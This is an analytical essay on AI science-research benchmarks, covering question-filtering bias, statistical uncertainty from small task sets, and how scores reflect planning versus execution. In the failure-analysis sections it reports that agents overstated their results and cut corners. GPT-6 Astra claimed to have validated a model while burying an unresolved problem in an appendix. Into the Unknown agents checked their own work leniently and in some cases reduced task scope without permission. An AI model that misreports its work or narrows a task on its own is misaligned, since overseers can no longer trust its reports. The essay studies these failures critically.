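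Wang and colleagues expect FrontierScience to be biased against OpenAI's models, because they discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models solved. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad track and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. GPT-5.2 might have had a larger lead without the filter.

Filtering by failure also makes defective questions more common. A model that answers correctly will fail a question with a wrong key, so that question survives the filter. Suppose experts write 200 drafts, of which 5% have wrong keys, and models solve 60% of the sound ones:

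- 10 drafts have wrong keys, and all 10 survive.
- 190 drafts are sound. Models solve 114 of them, and 76 survive.
- The benchmark therefore has 86 questions, of which 10/86 = 12% are defective.

More generally, if a share e of the drafts have wrong keys and models solve a share s of the sound ones, the defective share after filtering is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

The problem gets worse as models improve:

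| Sound drafts that models solve | Sound questions left | Defective questions left | Defective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 190 | 10 | 5% |
| 60% | 76 | 10 | 12% |
| 90% | 19 | 10 | 34% |

At the same rate of mistakes in writing, the share of defective questions rises from one in 20 to one in three. A perfect model would score only 66% on the last of these benchmarks, and its developers might conclude that the questions were very hard. The calculation slightly underestimates the score because it assumes that a model never matches a wrong answer key, when models and experts sometimes make the same mistake.

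This effect could explain some of the high error rates in expert-written benchmarks, though careless writing and poor grading also contribute. It will probably become more important. Huxiu reports that Raju and others spent six months collecting problems for TheoPhysEval, and that they had to make the problems harder with each new generation of models.

The simplest remedy is to review the questions again after filtering, when there are fewer to check and a larger share are defective. In the example, a reviewer would read 86 questions instead of 200. Removing eight of the ten bad ones would leave 2 defective questions in 78, or under 3%. FrontierScience's experts did a final review of the submitted questions, which should have caught some of these errors. Another remedy is to keep the easy questions, so that a question's inclusion depends on its quality and not on whether a model failed it.

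### Uncertainty from a small number of tasks

A benchmark with only a few dozen tasks gives an uncertain score, even if every task is flawless. Three rollouts of one task give less information than one rollout of each of three tasks, because an agent that knows the right approach to a problem will probably pass it every time, and one that has misunderstood the physics will keep failing.

In FrontierPhysics, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46 of its 168 rollouts (27.4%), with three rollouts on each of 56 tasks. If the rollouts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.274 × 0.726/168) = 3.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be about 27.4% ± 6.7 points. But the passes came from only 25 tasks, and the agent passed eight of those all three times, which suggests that rollouts on the same task are not independent.

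You et al. also used a bootstrap over tasks to calculate an interval for the pass rate. A program draws 56 tasks at random from the original 56, with repeats allowed, and keeps the three rollouts of each task together. It calculates the pass rate for that sample, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 17.9% to 36.9%, or about ±9.5 points. Its 168 rollouts therefore give only about as much precision as 85 independent ones would.

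More rollouts per task would not narrow the interval much. Based on the published counts, even unlimited rollouts on the same 56 tasks would leave an uncertainty of about ±8 points, because most of it comes from which tasks are in the benchmark. Three rollouts each on 112 similar tasks would reduce it to about ±6.7 points. A benchmark author who can afford more runs would therefore do better to spend the money on new tasks, if enough experts are available to write them.

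Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them, because both attempted the same tasks and some tasks are easier for every model. You and colleagues instead took the difference between the models' pass rates on each task. If the models were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. A program can therefore flip the signs of the differences at random many times and count how often their average is at least as large as the observed one. By this test, Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol could be due to chance, but its lead over the other models is probably real.

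The bootstrap fails when a model never passes. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Mistral Large 4 passed none of their rollouts, so every resampled score is zero and the published interval runs from 0% to 0%. But their true pass rates could plausibly be around 5%, because an agent with a 5% chance of passing a randomly chosen task would still fail all 56 about 6% of the time. Into the Unknown has only 15 tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's score of zero there is compatible with a true success rate as high as 18%.

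## What the scores show about planning and multi-step reasoning

Benchmark designers withhold the method so that they can infer from a right answer that the model found its own path to it. This inference is fairly reliable, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to find a path, because a model can find a good one and still fail.

### What a pass and a failure are evidence of

Suppose an agent finds a workable solution path with probability q, and then carries it out without a fatal mistake with probability e. Its pass rate is q × e. An agent that finds a path 27% of the time and never makes a fatal mistake afterwards has a pass rate of 27%. So does an agent that finds a path 90% of the time but makes a fatal mistake on 70% of those attempts. Perfect planning would raise the first agent's pass rate to 100%, but the second's to only 30%.

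Because e can't be more than 1, q is at least as high as the pass rate, provided that few passes come from luck or cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 27.4% of its FrontierPhysics rollouts in November 2026. But You et al. report that it got all the numbers right at least once in three attempts on 35 of the 56 tasks, so it found a route to the right numbers on most of them. At least 17 of those 35 tasks come from unpublished research, so the agent couldn't have copied the route from the contributor's own paper.

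A model that finds a path to a solution may not have planned it, since it may be recalling a standard method. Xuan's finding that the best solutions in REE mostly adapt or combine established methods fits this. *SqueezeBench* (2026) has a clear example in mathematics. Its agents try to improve the proved bounds, or records, on ten problems in combinatorics, and the proof checker Lean verifies every step. In October 2026, agents running newer models improved 19 of the 20 records, in one run of up to about two hours per record. One agent found a public Lean version of a published construction and adapted it, which the rules allow. For eight of the ten problems, at least one record is still behind the best published bound, so some of this progress may be catching up with the literature.

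Physicists also recall standard methods, and choosing the right one takes judgement. But a model that can only do this will go wrong when the familiar method doesn't apply. A task author can test for this by choosing a problem on which the standard approach gives a wrong answer. In a FrontierPhysics task on pulsar timing, GPT-6 Astra applied a standard threshold in all three rollouts without adapting it or checking that it suited the case, and all three failed.

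### PRL-Bench's scores

In April 2026 Zhang and colleagues ran six models on PRL-Bench, five times per task. The scores are average shares of the available points, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Overall | Best subfield | Worst subfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.27 | Quantum information, 47.64 | Astrophysics, 37.41 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 40.05 | Quantum information, 43.72 | Statistical physics, 25.87 |
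| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 37.83 | Quantum information, 42.67 | Statistical physics, 24.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.40 | High-energy physics, 40.46 | Astrophysics, 28.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.38 | Quantum information, 40.37 | High-energy physics, 30.99 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.89 | Quantum information, 38.16 | Statistical physics, 25.71 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that long-horizon reasoning, including autonomous planning, remains a major bottleneck, but their design makes this hard to establish. They kept the subtasks fairly independent so that an early mistake would not affect the rest, and the models still lost more than half the points. This is probably because many individual subtasks were too hard, or had faulty statements or answer keys like those in the sample task. The scores also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so they are a poor guide to how current models would score.

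Most of the models did worse in astrophysics and statistical physics than in other fields. Zhang and colleagues suspect that problems in these two fields are less standardised, so models learn fewer reusable templates from training. If they are right, part of the score in the other fields comes from recalled templates, and a correct answer is weaker evidence of planning. The tasks in these two fields may also have been harder.

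The judge model, GPT-5, also sorted the errors by type. For most models, about 45–55% were conceptual or formula errors, such as choosing an inappropriate theoretical model or formula. Calculation errors made up roughly 20–30%, and invalid derivation steps about 8–13%. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, 64% of errors were incomplete or unsupported answers. In many of its failed attempts, it repeated derivations, corrected itself several times, and introduced unsupported assumptions to keep the argument consistent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of strategic planning.

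Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have almost identical overall scores, so the scores alone don't show that one model mostly failed to finish and the other mostly chose the wrong physics.

The conceptual label is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a lack of knowledge, which is correct if the model never learned the right formula. But if the model learned the formula and chose another one, it planned badly, because an exploration-oriented task leaves the choice of framework to the solver. The judge would give both mistakes the same label, so nearly half of the errors can't be assigned to either cause.

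### What physicists found in the failed rollouts

In the audit of FrontierPhysics, the task authors tagged GPT-6 Astra's rollouts with reasons for failure, and a rollout could have several tags. Of the 143 recorded failures, 48% had a tag for weak rigour, 34% for poor physical intuition, 27% for mistakes with the literature and 26% for not following instructions. Physics mistakes, such as a wrong calculation or a misunderstood concept, were less common.

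When rigour was weak, the checking was often circular, because the agent's test of its result relied on the same wrong assumption as the result. In a task on the large-scale distribution of matter in the universe, the agent had to measure a characteristic length from a bump in a spectrum. Its program reported a precise length even for spectra that had no bump. The agent did not check its work properly, and a better plan at the start might not have prevented this.

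Other failures look more like bad planning. In a task on waves in a twisted spring, GPT-6 Astra treated the spring as a whole when it should have analysed the motion of individual coils, so it never explained how sideways motion and twisting affect each other. In a task on how polymers scatter radiation, it kept an incorrect sign convention and adjusted other parameters to fit it. It then claimed to have validated the scattering model, although it had recorded the unresolved problem in the appendix.

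It is hard to infer causes from these percentages, because some successful rollouts had the same tags. For example, all three rollouts of a task on defects in a magnetic model passed despite being tagged for both weak rigour and physics mistakes. If weak rigour were nearly as common among passes as among failures, it would explain little about why rollouts fail. The percentages also depend on the mix of tasks. You et al. list validation as a required activity in 84% of the tasks and planning in 41%, so agents had more opportunities to fail at validation than at planning.

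Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 randomly chosen submissions to Into the Unknown. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently, for example by treating a limited test as proof that it had met a broad requirement. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but documented the shortfall or continued with a worse solution instead of backtracking. In 21, it reduced the scope without permission.

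The most direct evidence of a planning problem in these analyses is that agents backtrack too little, since revising a plan is part of planning. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's new method beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data but lost to it when trained on all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it also missed its efficiency target and did worse on all three materials used to test whether it generalised, and then wrote the paper. The agent had no time limit, unlike a human researcher who might do the same with a deadline approaching.

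The three groups labelled failures in different ways:

| | PRL-Bench | FrontierPhysics | Into the Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the labels | A judge model, GPT-5 | Each task's author, with a check by the benchmark's reviewers | The benchmark's researchers |
| Labels allowed | Exactly one per subtask | Several per rollout | Several per submission |
| Work examined | Attempts by six models | All 168 rollouts of GPT-6 Astra | 64 submissions |
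| Most common label | Conceptual or formula error | Weak rigour | Lenient self-checking |

The findings depended heavily on the available labels. PRL-Bench's judge could not report weak checking because its instructions contain no such category, and Lee and colleagues' three behaviours do not include a lack of knowledge. The physicists tagged the wrong treatment of the spring as poor intuition and a literature mistake, but PRL-Bench would probably count it as a conceptual error, since the agent chose an inappropriate model.

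This may explain part of an apparent contradiction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is the main obstacle, while You and colleagues conclude that it isn't. GPT-6 Astra is also a newer model, and FrontierPhysics lets agents look things up, so both conclusions may be right about their own tests.

The physicists' tags deserve more weight than the judge model's labels, because the physicists read the agents' records and files before assigning them. Zhang and colleagues describe an analysis of full trajectories, but their published prompt gives the judge only the problem, the submitted answer and the answer key. The physicists were biased, however, because they knew which route had worked in their project and could easily see any other decision as poor intuition.

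Into the Unknown's sample may leave out the two newest agents, because Lee and colleagues write that they drew it from 105 submissions, while the benchmark has 135. They also had no valid submissions to compare with the failures.

Poor checking is the best-supported finding, because two groups found it independently in different kinds of work. The evidence of poor planning is weaker. It consists of the 34 submissions with too little backtracking, some of the failures of intuition, and an unknown share of PRL-Bench's conceptual errors.

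### The same task with and without the path

Comparing two otherwise identical versions of each task, one with the solution path and one without, would separate planning from execution more directly. Each agent would attempt both versions several times in separate sessions. The pass rate with the path then estimates e, and dividing the pass rate without the path by it gives an estimate of q:

| Pass rate without the path | Pass rate with the path | Estimated chance of finding a path |
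|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 25% |

Both agents score 20% on the ordinary benchmark, but planning is the main limitation only for the agent in the bottom row. The estimate assumes that the supplied path is about as easy to carry out as one the agent would choose itself.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar experiment in *InnovatorBench*. Their benchmark has 20 tasks in language model research, taken from 14 papers and scored on a scale where a baseline gets about 0 and the reference solution about 80. The agent normally doesn't see the reference solution, but in this experiment Claude Sonnet 4 received it as a hint straight after the task description.

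| Type of task | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 25.47 | 15.21 |
| Data filtering | 30.89 | 16.87 |
| Data augmentation | 22.73 | 1.00 |
| Loss design | 12.98 | 22.65 |
| Reward design | 11.56 | 15.06 |
| Scaffold construction | 36.63 | 21.04 |
| Weighted average | 24.01 | 13.88 |

A hint describing the reference method lowered the agent's average score by 10 points. It helped only with designing loss functions and rewards, the formulas that steer a model's training. Wu and colleagues think these tasks need the most exploration, so knowing the method saves the agent the hardest part. They think that on the data tasks, the agent tried to copy the reference method exactly and made coding mistakes that it avoided with its own simpler methods.

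So the supplied path was often harder to carry out than the agent's own, and the estimate of q is invalid because dividing the two averages gives 1.73, which can't be a probability. Wu and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher who followed the hint would get about 80% of the score, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 22.65 and 15.06 even on the tasks where the hint helped. For this model, execution was a bigger obstacle than planning. Newer models write much better code, so the result could easily be different now. With 20 tasks in six groups, one failed training run can also change a group's average a lot.

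In a smaller test, *AstroAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning for space missions, gave agents procedures that people had written for the tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved most at choosing which strips of ground a satellite should observe, where it could generate candidates, score each one and keep the best so far. It gained little on designing a network of relay satellites, which provides no service until the placement, routing and scheduling all fit together. Each result averages only five cases, but it makes sense that a procedure helps most when the agent can check its progress after every step.

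*Buildrix* (2026) distinguishes a clear objective from a known method. In 414 runs on eight building-engineering tasks, a clear and structured request raised the mean score from 27 to 75. Supplying expert knowledge did not raise the average, and it sometimes limited agents to the performance of the method it described. This was a small pilot, and its tasks were engineering jobs rather than research problems. Still, the effect of clearer requests suggests that a low score on an open task may reflect a misunderstanding of what the task's author wanted rather than poor planning.

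Some hints help agents without giving them a solution path. *MatToolBench* (2026) compared agents with and without hints on materials-science software, and agents consistently did worse without them on tasks that involve clicking through a program's windows. Many of those failures came from quirks of the software, such as a startup dialog that stops the agent from loading its file. An agent that knows about the dialog can avoid this failure without being any better at planning research.

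The effect also depends on the hint. *SciResearch-Eval* tested three hints on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, using tasks where the supplied simulator had the physics wrong. One hint improved all three models' scores for uncertainty ranges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. Another helped only Opus, and the third made no detectable difference. The researchers wrote the most useful hint after reading records of test runs, then repeated the test on fresh tasks.

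CritPt's checkpoints are a partial version of the experiment, since they reveal some of the path. FrontierPhysics does not report a full version, although it is well suited to one because each contributor knows a path that worked and could write it down in a page. The existing verifiers and most of the rubrics would still apply, but criteria that reward finding the method or the key papers would have to be left out of both versions. The experiment is impossible for Into the Unknown because nobody knows a path yet.

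### Why agents beat experts on REE and fail Into the Unknown

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of REE's problems in November 2026, and produced no valid paper in 15 attempts at Into the Unknown. The benchmarks differ in almost everything except the model:

| | REE | Into the Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A working solution to the problem | A finished paper, with code and data, and a new question |
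| Metric | Supplied | Conditions from a scientist, often with no single quantity to improve |
| Deliverable | A better solution | A paper, code and records |
| Passing rule | Beat the expert solution | Meet every condition |

The passing rule explains a large part of the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 met the scientist's targets in six of its 15 submissions to Into the Unknown. If only the scientific targets counted, as is more or less the case in REE, its success rate would be 40% instead of zero. Those six submissions failed on things that REE doesn't require, such as complete records.

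A supplied metric probably explains much of the rest. An agent that can measure its solution can check whether the last change helped, discard it if it didn't, and make good use of extra time. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports that extending the time budget to 48 hours raised its system's medal rate to 76%. *Into the Unknown* found no association between longer runs and better submissions. About half of its directions are exploratory, and on those the agent has to decide what to measure before it can check its progress.

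The starting point also matters. A REE agent starts with something that works, so it can make small changes to it. An agent testing whether a theory breaks down must design an experiment, run it and interpret the result, and a design mistake makes all the later work useless.

Other benchmarks mostly fit this explanation. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) provides a metric, a baseline and an expert solution for each of 12 problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. At least one model's average score beat the expert's on seven of them. This standard is easier than REE's because each win can come from a different model. Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate on FrontierCS 2, where the goal is to beat an existing solution, was about twice its pass rate on FrontierPhysics, which also grades a paper.

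Agents can still score low on tasks that have a metric. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that agents matched the published results on only a minority of the tasks in NatureBench, which come from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The agents in that test were older, and the published results may also have been harder to beat.

The ranking of models can also change with the benchmark's design. According to Faisal, Gemini 4 Argon passed 26 of the 48 tasks in FrontierCS 2 and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. In FrontierPhysics, GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2% of its rollouts and Gemini 4 Argon passed 8.3%. The four-task difference could be chance, but the larger gap in FrontierPhysics probably isn't. A model chosen from one leaderboard might therefore be a poor choice for a different kind of research.

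Both passing rules also discard information. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored existing runs from eight benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the contest scores separated the ten best agents. When the researchers recorded only whether each agent had beaten the median human, all ten tied. A higher bar would still hide differences between agents on the same side of it, so Dong and colleagues recommend graded scores. In REE this would mean reporting by how much each agent beat the expert solution.

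### Low scores beside proofs of open problems

These failures can be compared with AI's results in mathematics the same year. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. That same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer, as described in Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an internal model, some with proofs that a computer can check. *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* (黄, 2026) compares the release of those manuscripts with the poor results of ten models on PaperBenchX, a test of reproducing research papers.

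A correct result is the best evidence that an AI system worked through the steps itself when it solves an open problem in mathematics. The full solution couldn't have been in the training data, because nobody had it, and a proof shows the steps as well as the result. So low scores on research benchmarks can't mean that AI systems are unable to carry out long chains of reasoning or find an approach that no one has used before.

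Proofs suit AI partly because a program can check them. If a proof is written in Lean, the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the agent has to fix it. The checker replaces the judgement that agents made so badly in *Into the Unknown*. Experiments have no equivalent, because no program can check whether an experiment answers the question.

A checker also makes rare successes useful. If an agent has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one proof in 100 attempts, and the checker can identify the correct one. On a benchmark, the same agent would have a Pass@1 of only 1%. The public hears about famous proofs because they succeeded, while a benchmark also counts failed attempts. Some of the mathematical results also came from internal models that benchmark developers could not test.

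In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend largely on how quickly people and organisations change.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) provides good evidence for a gap of this kind. It tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents managed all the engineering: they reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame all but one technical obstacle without help. The experts criticized the research itself, citing problems such as too little justification for a small training set and a general claim based on a few examples.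 One agent, reviewing its own work, criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers" but did not fix it, and the expert also found the writing dense and heavily hedged. According to the survey of agent swarms, which describes what appears to be the same study, neither of the agents' papers made substantive progress and the experts rejected both.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer current. It is less clear that the gap is growing. Between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the pass rate on FrontierPhysics rose from 9.5% to 27.4%. On Into the Unknown, the share of integrity conditions met rose from 59.5% to 90.4%, and the share of conditions specific to the research direction rose from 66.8% to 80.0%. The main score, the number of valid papers, stayed at zero and so did not reflect this progress.
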